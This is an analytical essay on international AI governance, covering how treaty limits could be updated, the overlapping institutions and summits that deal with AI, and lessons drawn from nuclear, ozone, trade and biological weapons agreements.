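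Changing rules by vote weakens state consent, because a state can become bound by a rule that its legislature never approved. In 2006 a US federal appeals court considered whether later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members on methyl bromide exemptions were binding in American law. It treated them as political commitments that US courts could not enforce, partly because letting an international body make binding domestic law would raise constitutional problems. An AI body that changed its limits by vote could face the same objection.

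Proposals for AI treaties go further than any of these examples. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let the head of a new agency change training limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a council of 15 countries approved it, by majority if necessary. The United States and China would have seats but no veto, so other countries could impose a limit on both. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would instead leave decisions to the United States and China, partly because fewer governments would have to agree on each change. Rules could then change quickly when the two agreed, but either could block a change.

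Because AI changes quickly, a slow procedure could leave rules badly out of date. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls threefold a year, it drops by about 9 percent in 30 days, by two-thirds during a year-long adjustment like those of the Montreal Protocol, and by more than 80 percent in the 20 months it took to add novichoks to the chemical weapons schedules. Negotiators who expected each change to take 20 months would have to set the first limit at about a sixth of the level they considered dangerous.

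Alternatively, they could write the reductions into the treaty in advance. The Montreal Protocol did this for CFCs, cutting richer countries' consumption to a quarter of its 1986 level by 1994 and to zero by 1996, apart from essential uses. An AI treaty could lower its threshold by two-thirds every year unless members voted to stop. Legislatures would know the whole schedule when they ratified the treaty, and the limit would keep falling even if members deadlocked. The main risk is that the forecast behind the schedule is wrong. If progress in algorithms slowed, the treaty would soon restrict harmless models, and if the vote to stop required consensus, any government that benefited from the restrictions could block the correction.

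## One central body or many overlapping ones

A treaty that lowered its compute limit every year would need an organization to publish each new limit and handle complaints about it. Governments could create one or give the job to an existing one. More than a hundred international institutions deal with AI in some way, and none has authority over the rest.

### How a regime complex works

Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" for overlapping institutions in 2004, in a study of the rules on seeds and other plant material that breeders use. In 1983, members of the UN's food agency had agreed to treat this material as a common heritage. Under the 1992 biodiversity convention, each state has rights over the material in its own territory. In 1994, trade negotiators required members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to protect new plant varieties as intellectual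 property. No institution could settle which of these rules took precedence.

A government in a regime complex can take an issue to whichever forum suits it, a practice called forum shopping. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and the United States blocked it at the G7 the next year. Canada and France then moved the talks to the OECD, which led to the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. The United States joined it.

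Officials also copy ideas from one forum to another. In June 2019 the G20 adopted AI principles drawn from those OECD members had agreed on a month earlier. China, which belongs to the G20 but not the OECD, thereby endorsed principles that originated in the OECD.

The rules of overlapping institutions sometimes conflict. Members of the Montreal Protocol long encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Meanwhile, richer countries promised to limit HFCs under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty. The Montreal Protocol's members did not agree to phase down HFCs until 2016.

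Overlapping bodies can still leave gaps. The UN scientific panel is not allowed to study military AI, and WAICO covers only civilian uses. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that warfare and domestic surveillance were also largely missing from the UN's new forum on AI. Leaving out military AI makes each negotiation easier, but governments have done this so often that the subject is left mainly to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons.

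### Mapping the institutions

In *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, the political scientist Johannes Geith tries to measure this landscape using a dataset of international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024. Geith compares regime complexes by scale, diversity, density and hierarchy. These terms refer roughly to how many institutions there are, how much they differ, how closely they overlap and whether some rank above others.

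In 2025 Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg published an analysis that coded more than a hundred institutions. According to Guey and colleagues, they found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labor. The weak division of labor is the most worrying finding, because it suggests that many institutions do similar work while other work goes undone. The analysis covers how institutions relate to one another rather than what they value, so it can't show whether overlapping bodies agree. It also predates the UN panel, WAICO and Pax Silica, which have made the field less European.

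Membership in international AI initiatives is very uneven. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries, the members of the G7, belonged to all seven of the most important initiatives, while at least a hundred belonged to none.

### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance partly to include those countries. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasized adoption and economic growth. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, over half from Asia and Africa.

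The main result was an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs published on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw agreement emerging:

- AI has great promise if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Countries need to close the gaps in computing power, data and skills.
- Governments must protect human rights, and especially children.
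- Nobody can govern AI alone.

None of these requires a developer to do anything, and few governments would dispute any of them. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "institutional forms" of AI governance, a topic that includes the choice between one body and many.

Governments' statements show deeper disagreement. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no mention of human rights in the statements by Japan, Turkey or the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. Of the recurring themes, access to AI seemed most likely to lead to commitments.

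The second session's co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have the harder task of getting governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities before the UN reviews its digital agreements in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that universal membership makes the Dialogue legitimate but makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. Governments may not have long to try, since Tanner and colleagues report that the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session.

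### The AI summits

Governments have also met at a series of summits outside the UN, each with a different host.

| Summit | Emphasis | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Dangers of frontier models | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU; work begins on the International AI Safety Report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Safety commitments from 16 companies |
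| Paris, February 2025 | Investment and public-interest AI | Statement that the United States and Britain did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access and economic growth | Declaration by 86 countries and two organizations |

The emphasis of AI summits has moved from danger to growth. CEPA's *AI summitry growth beats safety* contrasts the repeated use of "risk" and "safety" at Bletchley with the New Delhi declaration, which contains neither word. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the United States and China both endorsed the declaration, which had no concrete commitments. Leading companies made two voluntary commitments in New Delhi. On the sidelines of the worldwide summit it was hosting, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led bloc, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*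 (2026).

The change suits many of the 86 countries, which have no frontier developers and care more about getting useful AI than about how others train it. But the summit series has no permanent organization to keep safety on the agenda when a host prefers another subject. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) finds that hosts still set the agenda and that the secretariat is ad hoc, which limits the summits' long-term influence. The next summit is in Geneva in 2027.

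### The case for and against centralization

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of trade, climate and other agreements to judge when one body works better than many. They treat centralization as a matter of degree and consider six issues. They take no side, though all three had joined a call for centralized AI agencies in 2019.

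**Political power.** Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with WTO rules, so the WTO has influenced agreements outside its own field. No AI institution has such influence. But the WTO's power depended on its strongest member, and by early 2020 the United States had disabled the WTO's appeals body. A central AI agency that Washington opposed would probably start weaker than the WTO is now.

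Efficiency is the clearest argument for centralization, at least for small countries and civil society groups. Separate bodies each need staff and experts, and every meeting takes participants' time and money. On 7 July 2026, the Global Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and a UN forum on the information society were all in session in Geneva, so a country with two AI diplomats could not attend all three at once.

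Negotiations among many parties are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. WAICO went from China's proposal to a signing in a year, but the agreement does not require members to restrict anything.

A central body may also be hard to change, and governments may be reluctant to replace it even if it works badly. Cihon and colleagues warn that a poor design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Companies would have only one organization to lobby, though large companies can afford to lobby many. In the summer of 2026, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were invited to the G7 summit, and executives from Anthropic, Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft joined heads of state on a new UN-backed AI commission.

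An agreement that everyone can join tends to have weak rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations light so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left anyway. The New Delhi declaration also accepted weaker terms in return for wider participation. Cihon and colleagues suggest splitting a subject into several agreements, so that reluctant powers can accept some of them. The planned US-China channel for AI incidents fits this approach, since neither government had to accept the other's views on anything else.

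Powerful countries are best at forum shopping, which means choosing the institution most likely to favor them. Developed countries moved talks on intellectual property away from a UN body that favored developing countries, and eventually into the WTO. In June 2026 the United States, which rejects UN oversight of AI, got 34 other countries to sign a statement in favor of AI growth. China proposed WAICO in response to forums led by Western countries.

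Separate institutions can still coordinate by linking their rules. Tanner and colleagues call the basic instruments "anchors" and the connections that others build to them "hooks". For example, a company's report under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process can connect to the EU AI Act's transparency duties. But such links need political support. G7 ministers updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention the process in their June texts. Separate bodies can eventually merge, as trade agreements did in the WTO, but that took almost half a century.

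### Four designs

The case for a central agency is strongest for the most dangerous AI, because a developer that one country refuses to regulate could harm all the others. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that overlapping institutions suit ordinary commercial AI, but that the most advanced AI follows a different political logic. This distinction is hard to apply because companies sell general-purpose models that belong in both categories. There is also little demand for a central agency. Chesterman, who worked as principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls that at a UN summit in 2024 there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious new institution.

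Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) instead see strengthening the existing institutions as the most desirable and realistic option. They consider the current regime complex, the set of overlapping institutions, promising but weak. In 2026, strengthening it could mean extending the Global Dialogue, giving the summits a permanent secretariat and agreeing on a common definition of an AI incident, none of which needs a treaty. But Roberts and colleagues name three obstacles to cooperation: rivalry between states, dysfunctional institutions and disagreement over priorities. Stronger secretariats would help mainly with dysfunctional institutions.

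Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues for a deliberately distributed network. It calls consolidation premature because no single body could understand the technology, respond quickly to new risks and meet the demand for access. The response to the Hugging Face breach gives this some support. METR published its investigation the next month, and the UN panel published its brief the month after that, without a central body assigning the work.

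*Aiming for AI Interoperability* cites Elinor Ostrom's research on fisheries and water supplies, which communities managed through many overlapping organizations, to support a similar approach. But in Ostrom's successful cases, users could usually watch one another and punish cheating easily, which rival governments can't yet do with AI.

Belfield proposes **layers that governments would add over time**:

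1. **National regulation.** Developers would notify their government before large training runs. Later they would have to submit risk assessments, and eventually they might need approval to train or release a model.
2. **An International AI Agency.** It would help align national rules and monitor compliance. It would grow out of the AI summits and the network of national safety institutes, beginning with joint evaluations and later trying out inspections of data centers.
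3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Only countries with regulation certified by the agency could import the most advanced chips. Suppliers would first give each chip a unique identity, and inspectors would later make random checks.
4. **An allied project.** The United States and its allies would train frontier models together.

This plan is attractive because governments can start before agreeing on the final design, and because access to chips gives countries a reason to take part. Belfield points out that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies.

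Events since 2024 have weakened the second layer. The network of institutes now concentrates on measurement, and the summits have shifted their focus to growth. The United States still controls chip exports, but it does not make them conditional on following safety rules. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms or distributed training made large concentrations of chips less important.

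### Jobs for one authority and jobs for several

The choice need not be the same for every function.

| Function | Better with one authority or several? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying a training limit | One | Someone has to see the whole training run |
| Setting a binding threshold | One per agreement | Companies could exploit two conflicting limits |
| Passing on emergency warnings | One contact system, with many sources | Officials must know whom to call, but no single source sees every incident |
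| Assessing the science | Several | Independent groups can find each other's mistakes |
| Developing safety tests | Several at first | Nobody yet knows which tests work best |
| Providing access and training | Several | Countries can choose between suppliers |
| Holding political talks | Several | Talks can continue elsewhere if one forum deadlocks |

Verification is the strongest case for a single authority. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP, and two inspectorates cover different groups of countries. A developer could split a run between the groups, doing 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in each. Each inspectorate would see a legal amount, but the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The inspectorates could prevent this by sharing their records, but then they would be working much like one organization. The United States and China could run the authority together, so it would not have to be a UN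 agency.

Competition works less well for safety rules than for tests. Regulators can compare tests from competing laboratories and use the better one, but when two institutions offer competing safety rules, companies and governments may choose the weaker set. Competition between suppliers can weaken their safety conditions in the same way.

### Adaptation or delay

Weapons treaties suggest that having several forums can speed up binding rules. In 1996, talks on landmines under a UN weapons convention produced only partial restrictions, because decisions needed consensus. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and 14 months later 122 countries signed a ban, though the United States, Russia and China did not. Talks on autonomous weapons have stayed mainly in the same UN forum and have still not produced a treaty. A breakaway agreement on frontier AI could be just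 as quick, but without the United States and China it would not cover most of the developers it was meant to control.

The main obstacle to binding AI rules therefore seems to be the stance of the leading states rather than the number of institutions. Merging every forum into one would not make the United States accept limits it opposes. Having many forums can still make it easier for governments to delay, because a government can send an issue to a weak forum and tell voters that it is acting.

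Governments do learn some things from one another in this scattered system. Researchers at George Mason University found that governments influence and imitate one another's AI policies, and that Spain's thinking has much in common with that of Latin American governments. This helps countries write their own rules, but it doesn't amount to agreement on shared ones.

Cihon and colleagues proposed checking whether AI institutions contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps without a central body telling them to. In 2020 they gave AI-enabled cyberwarfare and machines that outperform people at every task as examples of problems that international law did not clearly cover. Governments have since created new bodies for scientific assessment, discussion and access to AI, but have not concluded a binding agreement on either problem.

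## What comparisons with other technologies can show

No binding AI treaty has existed long enough for anyone to study its results, so people who argue for or against one usually reason by analogy with other technologies. They infer that two things alike in some ways are probably alike in another. How much evidence an analogy needs depends on its purpose.

Someone who wants to copy an older institution's design has to know why it worked. Inspectors can keep accounts of uranium because nobody can duplicate a kilogram of it. The same method could work for AI chips, but not for model weights, which can be copied. Uranium and chips can differ in most other ways, as long as they share the feature the method depends on.

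Showing that something is possible takes much less evidence than estimating its odds of success. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors watch their missile factories, and that one case refutes the claim that rival powers will never admit each other's arms inspectors. Estimating the odds requires counting the failures too. Ten successful treaties would mean a success rate of 91 percent if there had been one failure, but only 9 percent if there had been a hundred.

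People also use analogies to persuade, which requires only that the audience recognize the comparison. OpenAI's founders could explain their proposal quickly by writing "something like an IAEA". A call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" suggests urgency and secrecy before anyone has argued for either. If such a phrase wins people over, that shows how they think about nuclear history but not whether the plan would work.

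### Research on the nuclear comparison

Nuclear technology is probably the most common comparison in proposals about catastrophic AI risks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language research that was mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear experience. Hatz excluded works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, or that recommended nothing for AI. These rules make sense for collecting lessons, but they exclude some writers who think there are few lessons to collect, so the review can't show how many experts find the comparison useful.

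The 43 works cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz finds three uses of the analogy between AI and nuclear technology that do not require the two to be closely alike.

Researchers borrow concepts and theories from studies of other technologies. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined a model of a nuclear arms race with one of companies racing for a patent. They found that spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

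Researchers also draw warnings from these comparisons. Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project despite its strict security. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, since rivals would probably be close behind and leave little time for it. Boudreaux and colleagues warn, based on the Baruch Plan, that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it makes one country's lead permanent.

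Third, comparisons can widen the range of ideas that people take seriously. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that between 1944 and 1951 influential Americans seriously considered giving up their country's nuclear monopoly. Emery-Xu and colleagues have since revived the idea of international control for AI. The history shows that governments can discuss such a plan, but it isn't evidence that they would adopt one, because the nuclear plan wasn't adopted.

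Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also software, changes faster, belongs mostly to private companies and has not produced a shared fear like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz replies that these differences matter mainly to people who want to copy a nuclear institution. The differences can even be useful, because they can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

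This reply is right about borrowed concepts, but if similarities and differences both count as lessons, no comparison could turn out to be useless. A better test is whether anyone needed the comparison to learn the lesson. We already know that software is easy to copy, for example, without studying the IAEA. Ord's warning passes the test because the Manhattan Project provides evidence of how fast secrets leak from a closely guarded laboratory.

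Warnings from past failures also depend on similarity between cases more than Hatz allows. The failure of the Baruch Plan is relevant to AI only if its causes are present again. Historians can't test whether the plan would have succeeded without the veto dispute or without Stalin, so they can't be sure which cause mattered most.

### AI beside five other fields

The table compares AI with five fields that governments have tried to regulate internationally, using features that affect the design of an institution. Most of the entries are rough judgments. The nuclear and ozone columns describe the periods when governments were building the agreements in those fields.

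| Feature | AI | Nuclear technology | Civil aviation | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Finance | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable input | Chips in large data centers | Uranium and plutonium | Aircraft | The chemicals themselves | Bank transfers, but not cash | Little that ordinary laboratories lack |
| Number of producers | Few at the frontier; many people can modify open-weight models | Few countries | Few makers of large airliners; hundreds of airlines | Few manufacturers | Thousands of banks | Thousands of sites with suitable equipment |
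| Private ownership | Mostly private | Mostly state-run | Mixed | Mostly private | Mostly private | Mixed |
| Speed of change | Months | Years to decades | Years to decades | Years | Years, sometimes faster | Fast |
| Military value | High, and hard to separate from civilian value | Very high | Low for airliners | Low | Low | Disputed |
| Available substitutes | Few for general-purpose models | Other power sources, but no equal weapon | Few for long journeys | Good ones within years | Few for international banking | Other weapons |
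| Agreement on the harm | Weak | Strong about the bomb | Strong | Strong by about 1990 | Broad on money laundering | Very strong |

Counting the matches in each column would be misleading, because a design can fail if it lacks a single feature. Nuclear safeguards need an input that inspectors can find and measure. AI has such an input as long as dangerous training requires large data centers, so the lesson from nuclear safeguards applies only to large training runs.

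The Montreal Protocol was easier to agree on partly because ozone-depleting chemicals had little military value and companies soon had substitutes to sell. AI differs in both respects, and a developer told to stop training frontier models has no equally profitable product to switch to. An AI treaty could adopt the protocol's procedure for tightening limits by vote, but matching its success would be harder.

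Governments require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, because officials could not watch every account themselves. Cloud companies could similarly monitor customers who rent large numbers of chips, and they already keep most of the necessary records. This would work less well for developers that own their data centers, since they would be reporting on themselves.

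The table can't show how much rivals would tell each other about safety. On that question, Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's research on American efforts to share nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing more complex technology required more cooperation and trust, because each country risked exposing sensitive information. By this reasoning, AI companies in rival countries could exchange simple incident reports long before they could help secure each other's models.

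The choice of technologies in the table also affects the conclusion. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software, but by 2000 it had largely given up. Replacing aviation with encryption in the table would make AI look much harder to control.

### Whether treaties work

One way to avoid picking convenient cases is to gather all the existing studies, as Steven Hoffman and colleagues did for treaties in a 2022 review. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, they went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically. Co-author Mathieu Poirier said in an interview for Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, and that the team analyzed 53 treaties.

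The studies measured very different things, from trade to child labor, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain an estimate is. An estimated effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 gives a Z of 2, while an effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.05 gives a Z of 4. A high Z can therefore reflect a small effect that researchers measured precisely.

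Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarizes results showing that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The researchers found no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea or security. Some treaties were associated with harm. Child labor increased after countries joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them. By contrast, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with a fall in child labor, one of the largest benefits found in the studies of social outcomes and civil liberties.

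For treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

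Poirier and Hoffman report that smaller negotiating groups also tended to produce treaties with larger effects. The effects were largest when measured around the time of signing, much smaller at ratification, and absent when a treaty entered into force. The researchers think that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal duties that follow. Another possibility is that some governments sign once they have decided to change.

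These results are a reason to doubt that an AI treaty would work if it only required countries to report what they are doing. They are weaker evidence that adding penalties would make it work. Governments may agree to penalties mainly where they already expect to comply, in which case the penalties didn't cause the cooperation. The success of trade treaties would also be hard to repeat with AI, because trade treaties mostly open markets, which benefits members immediately, whereas a treaty limiting AI would close some markets.

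A finding of "no measurable benefit" can also mean that nobody has studied a treaty well enough, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge. An average for a whole field hides exceptions. Environmental treaties as a group showed no benefit, but *Lessons for COP30* credits the Montreal Protocol with phasing out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

A treaty's effect is hard to isolate, even for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, the most studied security treaty. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* concludes that the treaty probably made proliferation harder to do and easier to stop. Another CSIS essay argues that statistics can't show whether the treaty limited the spread. Countries that never wanted a bomb had every reason to join, so the treaty may not be why they went without one.

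Hoffman and colleagues measured average effects and did not count how many treaties succeeded, so their results can't give a success rate for treaties in general, let alone for AI treaties, which were not in the sample.

### How many organizations stay active

A treaty can also create an organization that does very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 international organizations that tried to promote free trade among their members, over the years 1948 to 2013. For each year, Gray sorted them into three groups:

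- Dead: the *Yearbook of International Organizations* did not list the organization or classed it as inactive.
- Zombie: it still operated, but its members traded less with one another than expected.
- Alive: it operated, and its members traded at least as much as expected.

The expected figure came from a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them. If the model predicted $10 billion of trade among an organization's members and they traded $9 billion, the organization counted as a zombie, even if it met often. About 52 percent of the organizations were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead.

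International AI institutions could also become zombies, since an organization can hold meetings for decades without making progress. But trade is only a rough sign of whether an organization is doing its job, because members may trade more for unrelated reasons and the organization may become useful for something other than trade. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, achieved little on free trade but developed what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. In a later policy brief, Gray instead suggests comparing an organization's current meetings and activities with its past ones.

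*Death of international organizations* finds that more than a third of the intergovernmental organizations created since 1815 have died. Its death rate differs from Gray's because it covers every field over two centuries, while Gray covers economic organizations over 65 years. Neither figure is the probability that a new AI organization will succeed, since such a body might have no trade to measure and might survive for a century without making AI safer.

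Gray's explanation may be more useful than the percentages. Organizations were more likely to stay alive if they could attract good staff and were free to carry out policy. Location affects recruitment. The Caribbean trade organization CARICOM put its secretariat in Georgetown when Guyana was relatively prosperous. As Guyana became one of the poorest countries in the region and Georgetown became more dangerous, the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts. Gray also expects organizations with similar aims to weaken one another by competing for staff. This is a concern for the many AI institutions, which also have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

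### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but has no system for checking compliance. People looking for a model to copy can easily overlook it because they naturally study organizations with inspectors, laboratories or at least a large staff. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an introduction to the treaty, reports that it had 187 members in September 2024 and an annual budget of just over $2.1 million. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* reports that its support unit started with three permanent employees.

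The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's original members and secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The convention lets members complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

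Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. By July 2001 they had a 218-page draft from the chairman, and speakers representing more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating countries supported it, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. On 25 July the United States rejected the draft and said that no changes could make it acceptable.

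The chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained the American objections in a speech reproduced in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). Many negotiators had modeled their approach on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Mahley called "seriously flawed" for biology. He said the ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognizable factories, which inspectors can list and visit. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant sites. Inspectors would see only a small selection, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. They might also expose trade secrets and American research on defenses against biological attack.

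Mahley's technical argument was serious, but other governments had weighed the same difficulties and still wanted to go ahead. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the protocol. Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the Clinton administration would probably have rejected it too. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, replied that the administration would have "embraced" the protocol. Agreement was not certain even without the American rejection, because some delegations wanted to dissolve the groups that coordinate export controls.

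Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have still not agreed on a verification system, so each government has to use its own resources to judge whether the others comply, as UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) points out. A working group is now discussing verification along with six other subjects. After its August 2026 session, it had five negotiating days left to finish its report for a review conference in 2027, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

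The convention may still do some good. No government openly claims a right to biological weapons, and the ban gives other governments a legal basis for objecting to a secret program. But its history shows that countries can agree almost completely about a harm and still fail to agree on inspections. Even if states share a fear of AI catastrophe, negotiators should expect the same arguments about trade secrets, military research and sites that inspectors would miss.

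Large-scale AI training is easier to inspect than biology because it needs thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. That advantage shrinks as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. AI would then resemble nuclear technology less and biology more, and inspectors who had started with a short list of large data centers would face something like the problem Mahley described. Governments that want a treaty based on inspecting data centers therefore have a reason to negotiate it soon and to plan for when inspections are no longer enough.

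### Whether to use analogies at all

Critics can point out that people often choose an analogy after reaching a conclusion. Advocates of strict control can cite uranium, and opponents can cite encryption. Both sides can also use the same case. Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" can say that inspectors in Iran detected violations, while opponents can say that detection did not produce a lasting settlement. Hatz adds that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it. Early work looked mainly at the scientists of the 1940s, while recent work looks more at later treaties and inspections.

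Defenders of analogies reply that officials will use them anyway. That gives researchers a good reason to correct bad analogies, but it does not make the good ones reliable. A better defense is that the alternatives also have gaps. A game-theory model can show exactly when cheating is worthwhile, but only after someone estimates the gains, penalties and chances of detection, and for AI these estimates are mostly guesses. The statistical studies use real cases, but none of those cases is an AI treaty.

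Governments can often answer technical questions better by running a trial than by drawing an analogy. To find out whether inspectors can count chips without exposing trade secrets, governments could have them try at a few data centers and secretly tell some of the operators to cheat. A trial can't show whether the United States and China would punish each other for a real violation, or keep an agreement after a change of government. On those questions, older agreements between rival powers are still the most direct evidence, though there are few of them and each had its own causes.
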